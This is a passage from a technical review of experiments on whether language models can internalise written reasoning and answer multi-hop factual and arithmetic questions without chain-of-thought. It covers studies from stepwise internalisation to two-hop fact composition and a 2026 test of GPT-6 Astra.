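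According to OpenAI's documentation, its latest models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol) don't support a setting with no reasoning, so testers have no official way to get an immediate answer from them.

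## Can written reasoning be trained into a model's parameters?

AI companies publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders can't trace an immediate answer from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 to a particular kind of training. They can do so in smaller experiments, where several researchers have taken a model that writes out its steps, trained it to stop writing them, and measured what it could still do. These experiments are a positive control: researchers produce the effect on purpose to find out what it looks like.

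### Copying a teacher's activations

In 2023, Deng and colleagues introduced a method that copies activations instead of words. A "teacher" model first learns to write out its steps. As it writes, it computes activations at every layer for every token of working, which together form a grid. The researchers kept only the diagonal of this grid, which runs from the bottom layer at the first token of working to the top layer near the last. This leaves one list of numbers per layer. Training then has three stages:

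1. A "student" model receives the teacher's diagonal activations in its own layers, right after the question, and learns to give the answer from them.
2. Another model, the "emulator", learns to predict these activations from the question alone.
3. The researchers connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on questions and final answers.

GPT-2 Medium scored 2% on products of two five-digit numbers when trained only on questions and answers, and 96% when trained with this method. On GSM8K word problems, the method raised the model's score only from 17% to 22%, compared with 44% when the model wrote out its steps.

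Before the third stage, the GPT-2 Medium system solved 9.4% of a set of GSM8K problems, and the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps. After that stage, the system solved 21.9%, but the translations no longer made sense. When the researchers froze the emulator and trained only the student, accuracy reached 13.0%, so most of the improvement depended on letting the system depart from the teacher's steps.

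The finished system also consists of two joined networks rather than the teacher with new parameters, so it is closer to distillation than to internalisation as Tsilivis and colleagues define it.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng and colleagues' 2024 method, stepwise internalisation, needs only one network. It starts with a model that has learned to write out its steps, then deletes those steps from the training examples a little at a time, from the beginning of the reasoning onwards.

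The written method for 12 × 34 adds 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. With the digits reversed, 48, 360 and 408 become 84, 063 and 804.

| Stage | Working the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the text no longer includes the number 48, but the answer still depends on it. The model has to either compute 48 inside its layers or find another way to the answer there. By stage 6, it has to work without 360 in the text as well.

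Let x be the question, z₁, …, zₘ the tokens of working and y the answer. After the first s tokens of working are removed, training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise −log P_θ(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x), which makes the remaining working and the answer as probable as possible. In the multiplication experiments, s rose by eight with each pass through the training data, so removing 246 tokens of working took about 31 passes.

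The table below gives the accuracy of models trained only on questions and answers, models trained with stepwise internalisation, and models that wrote out their steps.

| Task and model | Answers only | Steps removed | Steps written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 95% | 100% |
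| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The multiplication results are a very clear positive control. The network and the problems are the same in each row, and the answers-only score is close to zero for five digits or more, so the written steps must account for the difference in scores.

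On word problems, removing the steps during training closed about 40% of the gap between Mistral's answers-only score and its score with written steps, but only 7% of the gap for Phi-3. The working for a word problem was only about 24 tokens long, a tenth of the length of the working for nine-digit multiplication, so length alone can't explain why it was harder to internalise. A more likely reason is that long multiplication follows the same pattern every time, while each word problem needs a different series of operations.

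The training was also fragile. In two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, one network learned to answer without written steps and the other failed. On seven-digit problems, training failed when 16 tokens were deleted per pass instead of eight, and results were much worse when the steps were deleted from the end instead of the beginning. GPT-2 Small never learned to do 11-digit multiplication without any written steps, but with some of them removed it still got over 70% of the answers right, at four times the speed.

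Ordinary reasoning training teaches a model to write useful steps but doesn't then remove them on a careful schedule. So these results show that internalisation can happen, but not that it happens as a by-product of ordinary training.

### Skipping straight to the answer

A simpler approach is to let a model reason at length, keep only its final answers, and train it to give those answers directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, using four techniques that make a model work through a problem before it answers. The title uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1).

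The method needs no answer key. For tasks with a single right answer, the researchers have the model answer each question several times with its slow technique and keep the questions on which its answers mostly agree. They then train the model to give the majority answer without the intermediate text.

This training worked for several of the techniques. One rewrites the prompt to remove biased opinions and irrelevant details, another rephrases the question, and a third breaks the task of judging a piece of text into parts. In some cases the trained model did better than the slow technique it learned from. But The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails* reported that the approach failed for chain-of-thought on complex maths problems.

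This may be because the model trains only on questions paired with answers, not on the working itself, just as Deng and colleagues' answers-only models did. If a network can't learn a task from answers alone, having a slower version of the same model supply the answers makes little difference. Rephrasing a question, by contrast, may not involve a long chain of results that each depend on the last, so the model has less to discover on its own.

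Training a model to imitate one that reasons can also just make its replies longer. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned from a version of itself with thinking mode on. Afterwards, its replies in non-thinking mode averaged more than 16,000 tokens, up from about 3,700. Any improvement could come from reasoning in the visible text, as with the longer non-thinking replies that Zhu and colleagues measured.

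### Counting without writing the totals

It is hard to tell what a network has learned in place of its written steps when the task is multiplication or word problems. Tsilivis and colleagues used a simpler task, the modular counter, which means keeping a running total that wraps round to 0 at some number n. If n is 5 and the inputs are 3, 4 and 1, the total goes from 0 to 3, then to 2 (because 7 wraps round), then to 3. The network reads 15, 20 or 25 inputs and must give the final total.

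The researchers compared three kinds of training. In end-to-end training, the network saw only the inputs and the final total. In chain-of-thought training, it also learned to write every running total in between. In internalisation training, it first learned to write the running totals and then saw examples with more and more of them missing.

They tried three schedules for removing the totals. With six inputs, the full working is q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄, q₅, q₆, where q₆ is the answer. At the third stage, the examples contain:

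- q₃, q₄, q₅, q₆ if totals disappear from the left
- q₁, q₂, q₃, q₆ if they disappear from the right
- q₃, q₆ if the network learns to take longer and longer leaps, which the researchers call an inductive schedule.

For the main comparison, they trained a four-layer network 30 times in each setting and counted a run as a success if it got more than 95% of test problems right. End-to-end training failed, chain-of-thought training succeeded, and removing totals from the left often succeeded. This last method even worked for tracking rearrangements of three objects, where the order of the inputs matters. There were far more possible input sequences than training examples, so the networks could not have succeeded by memorising answers.

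In a separate comparison on counters with n equal to 3, 5 and 7, removing totals from the left worked about a third of the time, and removing them from the right never worked. The researchers suspect this is because their networks rely on the position of each token. Removing totals from the left keeps the hardest step, where the network must make up for all the missing totals, in one place, while removing them from the right moves that step at every stage. Deng and colleagues offered a different explanation for the same pattern, which is that the last steps depend on all the earlier ones and there are few positions left before the answer in which to compute them. Neither team tested its explanation directly.

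### Width instead of depth

Some of the successful networks had only one layer, so they can't have carried out the written steps one after another in successive layers. Tsilivis and colleagues also compared networks of different shapes with about the same number of parameters. At 20 million parameters, for instance, the networks had four wide layers, ten narrower ones or 25 even narrower ones. The wide, shallow networks succeeded more often, and the 25-layer networks were poorly suited to the task. This doesn't rule out deep networks carrying out the steps layer by layer, since they may just be harder to train this way.

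With the 2023 method, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small got only 10% of five-digit multiplications right, while the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium got 96%. Deng and colleagues suggested that the smaller network might have too few layers for the intermediate calculations, but stepwise internalisation later raised its accuracy to 95%.

A shallow network can succeed because it doesn't have to add the inputs in order. One layer can add neighbouring inputs in pairs, the next can add those sums in pairs, and so on, so five layers are enough for 25 inputs. Or the network can add everything at once and then take the remainder. For the inputs 3, 4 and 1, the sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. This is the same answer as adding in order gives, but the intermediate total of 2 never appears.

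Counters that wrap at a prime number, such as 11 or 13, were harder to internalise than those that wrap at 14, 15 or 16, even though the networks learned to write out the steps for all of them. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a network can split some counters into smaller ones. For example, it can count modulo 15 by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately and combining the results. They proved that a network can do this with a width that depends on the sum of the smaller numbers, here 3 + 5 = 8, whereas 13 can't be split. This can't be the whole explanation, because their construction doesn't split 16, a power of 2, yet 16 was easier than 11 or 13. Still, how well a model writes out a procedure is a poor guide to how easily training can internalise it.

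### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

In runs with n equal to 3 and 4, accuracy on an out-of-distribution test fell as the written working got shorter. Networks that still wrote out every total did almost as well on this test as on familiar inputs.

The size of the sums may explain why. Suppose a counter wraps at 5 and reads 25 inputs. In training, every input from 0 to 4 was equally likely, so the sum was usually near 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. The out-of-distribution test used larger inputs more often, which puts the sum near 80. A network that adds up all the inputs and then finds the remainder will hardly ever have seen a sum that large. A network that writes out its steps doesn't have this problem, because each step only adds a number from 0 to 4 to a running total from 0 to 4, and it has seen every such combination many times.

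This fits the researchers' hypothesis that a shallow network has to learn the remainder over many inputs at once and can't learn this robustly from the training examples. Greater depth improved out-of-distribution accuracy when n was 2, but not when it was 3 or 5.

The gradual schedule was not essential. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on a random mixture of examples with every length of working, each marked to show how long the answer should be. The same network could then answer immediately or write out all the totals, depending on the marker. When it wrote them out, it could also do well on the out-of-distribution test, unlike networks trained on the gradual schedule.

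The mixture result makes accidental internalisation in commercial models more plausible than it seemed from Deng and colleagues' fragile training runs. As Tsilivis and colleagues note, ordinary text also mixes long explanations with short ones. But their networks were tiny, did one task at a time and trained on examples that all came from the same procedure. Nobody has shown that the looser mixture in a commercial model's training data has the same effect.

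### A proof for one simple case

Tsilivis and colleagues proved perfect internalisation only for the task with a hidden selection of bits. The input has d bits, and the answer is the parity of the k selected bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise.

It is very hard to learn from answers alone which bits matter. With 20 bits and nine hidden positions, there are 167,960 possible selections. A guess that contains only eight of the nine positions gives the right answer half the time, the same as chance, so a network gets no signal that it is close.

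Written steps provide that signal. The first step gives the parity of the first hidden bit, the second gives the parity of the first two, and so on until the last step gives the full answer. Each step includes one more hidden bit than the one before.

When the one-layer network in the proof answers directly, it computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d), where the x's are the input bits and the w's are parameters. The function σ is fixed in advance and gives 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones. Training then goes as follows:

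1. All the w's start at zero. The network learns to write out every step, and in doing so changes the w for the first hidden bit to −1.
2. The researchers delete the first step, so the network must now begin with the parity of the first two hidden bits. It already has the first, so it only has to change one more w to −1.
3. They repeat this until no steps are left. The w's are then −1 for the k hidden bits and zero for all the others.

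If three hidden bits are all 1, the sum is −3, which is odd, so the network answers 1. The proof guarantees that, with enough training examples, there is a high probability that this works for every possible input and takes time that grows only polynomially with d. In the proof, the parameters are rounded to whole numbers after each phase, but in experiments the method also worked without rounding.

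This satisfies the strict definition of internalisation, but the final network doesn't carry out the written procedure. It adds up all the selected bits and checks once whether the sum is odd, whereas the written procedure updates the parity one bit at a time.

The proof also avoids the difficulty that hurt the counting networks' performance, because σ already distinguishes odd from even. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is the main reason the theorem guarantees success on all inputs while their trained networks did badly on unfamiliar ones.

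### When the pattern changes

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in the training data can determine whether a network learns to reason step by step. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on short chains of equations, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, with all arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. The network had to give the value of the last variable without writing out any working.

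When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the network, trained on problems of up to five steps, got 100% of those right, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. By swapping activations between problems, the researchers found that it stored the result of each step and used it in the next. When they stopped it from looking back at earlier equations, it failed completely.

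This is latent reasoning but not internalised reasoning, because the network had never written the steps out. It learned from answers alone, perhaps because its training included problems of every length from one step up, whereas the end-to-end networks of Tsilivis and colleagues had to start with problems of at least 15 steps.

When the researchers shuffled the equations in training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, even when the test problems were in the right order. On those ordered problems, the network scored 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. The network trained on ordered equations showed only a slight drop as the number of such equations rose. In the example above, a network can get the right answer by ignoring the variables and combining the numbers as they appear (6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9). This doesn't work if the second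 equation is b = 3 − a, because the 6 and the 2 then have to be subtracted.

Lin and colleagues found similar failures in commercial models of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. It did better than that on nine-step problems that never subtracted a variable. The evidence that these models used the same shortcut is weaker than for the small network, because the researchers looked only at their answers, and subtracting a variable could simply be harder for them. But the results show that the number of steps a model can handle without writing them out depends heavily on the form of the problem.

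### A harder case: reading long documents

Veselka (2026), in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, applied the idea to much larger models, Qwen3 VL 32B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The models had to answer questions about documents that can run to hundreds of pages, given as images.

Veselka generated written reasoning that lists the most relevant pages in descending order of relevance, with the evidence on each. In 95% of the training examples, the prompt included a control token to request this reasoning, and the reasoning came before the answer. The other 5% had neither.

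The final model was a blend of the original and the newly trained one: θ_merged = θ_base + α(θ_trained − θ_base). An α of 0 gives the original model, and an α of 1 gives the fully trained one. With α at 0.5, Mistral wrote out its reasoning on 77% of questions and averaged 1,637 tokens. With α at 0.25, it wrote no separate reasoning and averaged 132 tokens, but scored about the same on the main benchmark, MMLongBenchDoc (47.5 compared with 47.6). Veselka concluded that the model with the lower α had internalised the reasoning and was carrying out a compressed version of it.

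The comparison models trained on the same answers without the reasoning. These are the scores on MMLongBenchDoc with α at 0.25:

| Training | Control token | Qwen3 VL | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | On | 55.8 | 47.5 |
| With reasoning | Off | 52.4 | 45.4 |
| Answers only | On | 51.4 | 42.4 |
| Answers only | Off | 52.2 | 43.0 |

One of the three pieces of evidence for Veselka's argument is that training with reasoning helped and the control token alone did not. That is true on this benchmark, and it shows that the reasoning made the training more useful. But switching on the token and allowing longer replies raised the answers-only Mistral's average over several visual benchmarks from 77.9 to 83.8, more than half of the way to the 87.8 that Mistral reached with reasoning training and the token on. Much of Mistral's overall gain therefore didn't depend on training with reasoning.

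The second piece of evidence is that scores fell when Veselka removed the token from models trained with reasoning. Veselka takes this to mean that the token switches on an internal procedure, and that the models hadn't just learned more from better training examples. However, only one training example in 20 came without the token, so the models may do worse without it because they had little practice in that format. The token also tends to make replies longer. On a variant of the same benchmark, Mistral scored 49.3 with the token and 49.2 without it, compared with 44.3 for the answers-only model without the token. Mistral therefore kept nearly all the benefit of reasoning training without the token that supposedly switches on the procedure.

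The last piece of evidence is that the model writes out its reasoning when α is raised. This shows that the same parameter change contains the habit of writing reasoning out, but not that the model reasons silently at a lower α. The training could have taught the model both to find the relevant pages and to write about them, and a lower α might be enough for only the first. The nearly equal scores at both settings also fit this explanation, since they suggest that writing the reasoning out added little.

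The replies were short, but Qwen's averaged 250 tokens after reasoning training, compared with 141 for the answers-only version, which leaves some room for visible working before the answer. Veselka acknowledges that the evidence is only behavioural and doesn't show how the models represent what they learned.

Unlike the multiplication experiments, this study has no task that the model clearly could not do without the written steps. GPT-2 Small went from 0% to 99% on nine-digit multiplication, which leaves little doubt that the steps made the answers possible. But reasoning in the training data could have helped in many ways when a model that already scored 52 on a benchmark rose to 56. Commercial models are usually more like this one, because they can already answer many questions without written steps before any reasoning training. Even if such training does move some of their written reasoning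 into their parameters, results from the small networks suggest that the models will often learn a different procedure from the written one, and that it will fail sooner on unfamiliar problems.

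## Could the model be recalling answers or using shortcuts?

A commercial model can answer many questions without written steps, but some of those questions and their answers may have been in its training data. Greenblatt ran into this problem while looking for mathematics problems for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Claude Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80 to 90% of the problems in three well-known sources: MATH, a standard benchmark of competition problems, and past papers from the AMC and the AIME, a contest students qualify for by taking the AMC. The same model scored 45% on the more obscure and mostly easy problems that Greenblatt then collected.

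The model's success on the well-known problems was also unrelated to their difficulty. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, because they take more steps, which have to fit into a fixed number of layers. Recall doesn't have this limit. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the answer to the hardest problem is no harder to store than the answer to the easiest.

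Other possible causes of a flat pattern don't fit here. Opus 4.5 rated the problems' difficulty itself, but its ratings weren't meaningless, because they predicted its success on Greenblatt's own set. Nor did it find all the well-known problems easy, since it should then have scored far more than 45% on them.

On Greenblatt's set, success fell smoothly as difficulty rose. A smooth decline is weaker evidence for computation than a flat pattern is for memory, because a mixture of the two also produces a smooth decline. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the problems, regardless of difficulty, and solves the rest with a probability f that falls from 80% on the easiest problems to 10% on the hardest. Its accuracy is then m + (1 − m)f. If m is 0.9, accuracy falls only from 98% to 91%, which looks almost flat. If m is 0.3, accuracy falls from 86% to 37%, and about four in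 five of the model's correct answers to the hardest problems still come from memory, even though the decline looks like computation.

Models may also be more likely to have memorised answers to easy problems, which probably appear in more textbooks and on more websites. So a smooth decline in accuracy as problems get harder makes it unlikely that a model memorised all the answers, but it may still have memorised many of them.

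Greenblatt also found that Opus 4.5 did about equally well on problems of similar difficulty from different sources, including a contest held after its training data ends. Only about 40 of the 907 problems came from that contest, though, so the margin of error is about 15 points. Most of the problems are not printed next to their answers. Greenblatt's best guess is that most of the problems are in the training data, some with their answers, and that contamination could plausibly have affected the scores.

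### Skipping the middle fact

Multi-hop questions make recall easier to rule out, because researchers can name the intermediate fact and check that the model can state each fact separately. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Games. The year 1984 is called the bridge because it links the two facts. The question doesn't mention the year, and the model must answer without writing it.

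A model can get this right without using 1984. Johansson is American, so many texts mention her and the United States together, and the model may associate the two. It could also ignore Johansson and guess, since the United States is a common answer to questions about countries and has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country.

Yang and colleagues built a set of questions meant to block both shortcuts. They made about 100,000 questions from linked pairs of facts in Wikidata, a public database. Most companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead. They removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names, which would exclude the Johansson question. This left 7,232 questions.

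To catch guessing, they also asked each model the same questions with the subject left out. For example, they asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year "the person" was born. If a model still answered correctly, they dropped that question for that model. They also discarded replies in which the model wrote down the bridge.

They then measured how often a model answered the two-hop question correctly when it knew both facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o scored 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out the middle step.

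These averages combine very different scores for different kinds of bridge. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. The average is low mostly because about 96% of the questions had a year as the bridge, while only 166 had a country.

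Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because their training data often presents facts about countries together or already combined. Some of these questions may also barely require two steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt observes that "17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a model can treat it almost as his name. Similarly, a model may retrieve a university's country when it recognises the university, leaving only the anthem to look up.

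Shortcuts make a large difference to scores. When Yang and colleagues built a similar set of questions without their safeguards, models scored about three times as high. In an older test, Compositional Celebrities, they found that the subject and answer of 85% of the questions appeared together in a single public collection of training text. This doesn't prove that models used a shortcut on all of those questions. Subjects and answers that often appear together are also likely to be well known, which could make it easier to reason about them without a shortcut.

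The training data of one model, OLMo 7B, is fully public, so the researchers could confirm that it had never seen the subject and answer of a question together. They followed its progress through 557 saved versions. For 110 questions, the model knew both facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point. For 12 of the 13, it learned the separate facts before it began answering the two-hop question. That is the order one would expect if the model was combining the facts, though it rarely managed to.

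### Teaching a model invented facts

Filtering can't remove every shortcut when the training data is secret. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training models on made-up facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. A model that has learned both facts should be able to give the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

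The researchers invented 693 such pairs of facts and wrote each fact in 30 different ways. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, answered both with and without the middle step, so that the models might learn a general way of combining facts. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test.

Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the facts and did well on the test when they wrote out the middle step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers could measure answer probabilities for two of the models, and both gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other answers.

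One possible reason is where in its layers a model stores facts. To answer the question in one forward pass, the model has to identify Hay before it can look up where Hay was born. If the birthplace is stored in lower layers than the marriage, the model has already passed those layers by the time it identifies Hay. But if facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%, not at chance.

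Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the bottom layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and the layers above on the birthplaces, but the model still failed. They also tried rewarding it for representing the bridge (here, Hay) in its activations partway through the pass. It learned to do this for the questions it trained on but not for new ones.

The models did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of reasoning because, as the researchers acknowledge, a document that mentions both Russ and Showing can teach the model to connect them directly. Placing information about ten other couples between the two facts brought accuracy back to chance.

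The most important experiment combined invented facts with real ones. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had already learned in its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, it answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts involved, so it correctly answered nearly a third of the questions it could have been expected to answer.

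Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning. No text could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky, because she is fictional and the new training data never mentioned him. The model also gave the correct answers higher probability than it gave the same answers when they were shuffled among the questions, so a general preference for popular answers can't explain its success.

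Some of the invented names might give clues. For example, Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, which could help a model guess that a person was born in Finland. But a surname wouldn't help it guess a favourite programming language, and a model that guessed Finland would still have to find the requested fact about Finland. The argument that the model used two steps is therefore still strong, although the score of 20% shows that it did so unreliably.

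### Real facts in unlikely combinations

Greenblatt used real facts but combined them in ways that probably nobody has written down. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding rubidium's atomic number to 1900. That number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard.

Each type of question in the dataset has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score less than 5%, and the same is true of the intermediate values. Greenblatt also avoided closely related facts, and descriptions like "17th US president" that a model could resolve as it reads. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning, so missing knowledge and faulty questions can't explain much of its failure when it couldn't.

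| Model | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | At or near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | At or near chance |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | At or near chance |

Without filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions right, and Opus 4 got 17% and 5%. Filler tokens raised both models' scores. GPT-4's three-hop score is no better than guessing could achieve.

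In many of these questions, the intermediate answer is a year. GPT-4o could use this kind of intermediate answer only about 6% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test. The two sets of questions differ, but Gemini 3 Pro's scores suggest that newer models have become much better at using them.

Gemini 3 Pro may sometimes have used hidden written reasoning here, as it may have on the maths problems. Greenblatt thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that this greatly inflated its scores, partly because the model did so badly on four-hop questions, which would have been easy with written reasoning.

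Gemini 3 Pro's individual answers don't look like guesses based on fame. It was asked for the flower of the Nth state to join the union. It answered correctly when N was Pushkin's age at death (37, so Nebraska) but failed when N was the atomic number of nickel (28, so Texas), although far more is written about Texas. Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in which questions it got right.

The choice of facts also affects scores. On a set of two-hop questions limited to facts that Greenblatt thought were better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini 3 Pro is unusually good at remembering award winners, who were left out of this set. So a model's score on one set of two-hop questions may not carry over to a set that uses different facts.

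Chaining facts is much easier when the model doesn't have to recall them. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the possible facts for each step, such as a list of Nobel winners by year. When the problem and tables were repeated, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. With the tables, the task only requires matching text from one table to the next, but the result suggests that much of the usual difficulty is in retrieving each fact from the parameters in time to use it in the next step.

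### Adding recalled numbers

Recalling several facts is also easier when none of them depends on another. In January 2023, Leo Gao hypothesised that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. One of Gao's test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

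Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). Opus 4.5 got this wrong every time, while Gemini 3 Pro got it right about 80% of the time with filler tokens.

Greenblatt found the same pattern with larger sets of questions. Opus 4.5 correctly added 85.7% of pairs of recalled numbers, and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The harder questions used a slightly different mix of facts, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A model can look up two numbers at the same time in the same layers, but it can't look up the element until it has finished the addition.

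Sums of more than two numbers were harder than Greenblatt expected. But when Gemini 3 Pro had to recall and add six numbers, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, even though the totals were typically around 288. If the model were recalling stored totals, there would be no particular reason for its wrong answers to be close. Its answers also tended to be too low, especially for sums of three or four numbers, and Greenblatt suggests that it may sometimes leave out a number.

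### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

Without chain-of-thought, earlier models could solve maths problems that take people two or three minutes. Early estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were around 30 minutes, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough range of 15 to 40 minutes. Subramani suspected that Astra did so well because OpenAI had trained it on the test problems, so he tested it in September 2026 with 24 new questions he had written. He left the answers out of his post to keep them out of future training data.

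Several of the questions are versions of the same puzzle with different starting points. The shortest asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. In the others, the model must first work out the city, starting from the Danube, a city on the Danube, or Einstein's place of birth.

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
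|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so the small difference between the results for the Danube and Ulm could be chance. The fall from 62% to 20% is harder to attribute to chance. It comes from adding one very well-known fact, which suggests that the problem was the length of the chain rather than the obscurity of the facts.

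This puzzle allows some shortcuts. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could find the right name without working out the river. Many surnames are also similar in length, which makes the element easier to guess. But a model that relied entirely on these clues should do equally well from every starting point, and Astra did better from some than from others.

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol, though he stresses that the test wasn't systematic. He no longer strongly suspects contamination, because he had just made up many of the questions himself. Astra's answers to new trivia questions are good evidence that it can chain facts, but they can't show whether OpenAI trained it on particular maths problems.

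Astra also got every question right on a lookup task with up to ten hops, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The word "lookup" suggests that the task supplies its facts in the prompt. If so, it is more like the table tasks Opus 4.5 succeeded at than like Subramani's questions, and we can infer little from the result about how many facts Astra can recall in sequence.

Subramani favours the explanation that Astra runs some of its layers more than once. The model could then find one fact in its upper layers and use it to look up another fact stored in the lower layers when it runs them again. This would solve the ordering problem that Balesni and colleagues considered. But Raschka, discussing the reported design, points out that a larger ordinary model could also do more of its work before each token, so Astra's results don't by themselves show that repeated layers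 are responsible.

### Why real facts combine more easily

It is still unclear why models can combine real facts, or a real fact with an invented one, but fail completely with two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues found that differences in training length, learning rate or the number of paraphrases did not explain this.

They suggest that the difficulty arises because the bridge has to serve as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To look up where Hay was born, it needs "Hay" as an input, and the activations that serve one purpose may not serve the other. Writing the name down removes the problem because the output then becomes an input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that models often find the bridge correctly, but the higher layers don't use it.

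This explanation has to account for Scala, which the model also learned to produce after Hassan-Virtanen's name. Perhaps the model's original training had already prepared it to use Scala in both roles, because the language appears in so many contexts, while that training included no such range of uses for Hay.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this idea in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For the rest, it gave only separate facts and never used them as a bridge to anyone else.

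Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of presenting the combined facts. With the best one, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people whose combined facts it had been given but whose questions it had not trained on. For people without combined facts, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% under every method, even when the model knew nearly all of the separate facts. They conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. The 76% accuracy may therefore come more from memory than from reasoning.

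Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found much the same when the bridge had never appeared in a two-hop training example. Standard transformers and an existing design that repeats its layers both answered almost none of these questions. The researchers then built a version of that design that passes the bridge into the second run of the layers in the form the model uses for words it reads. Two of its three variants answered almost all the questions correctly when trained only on answers.

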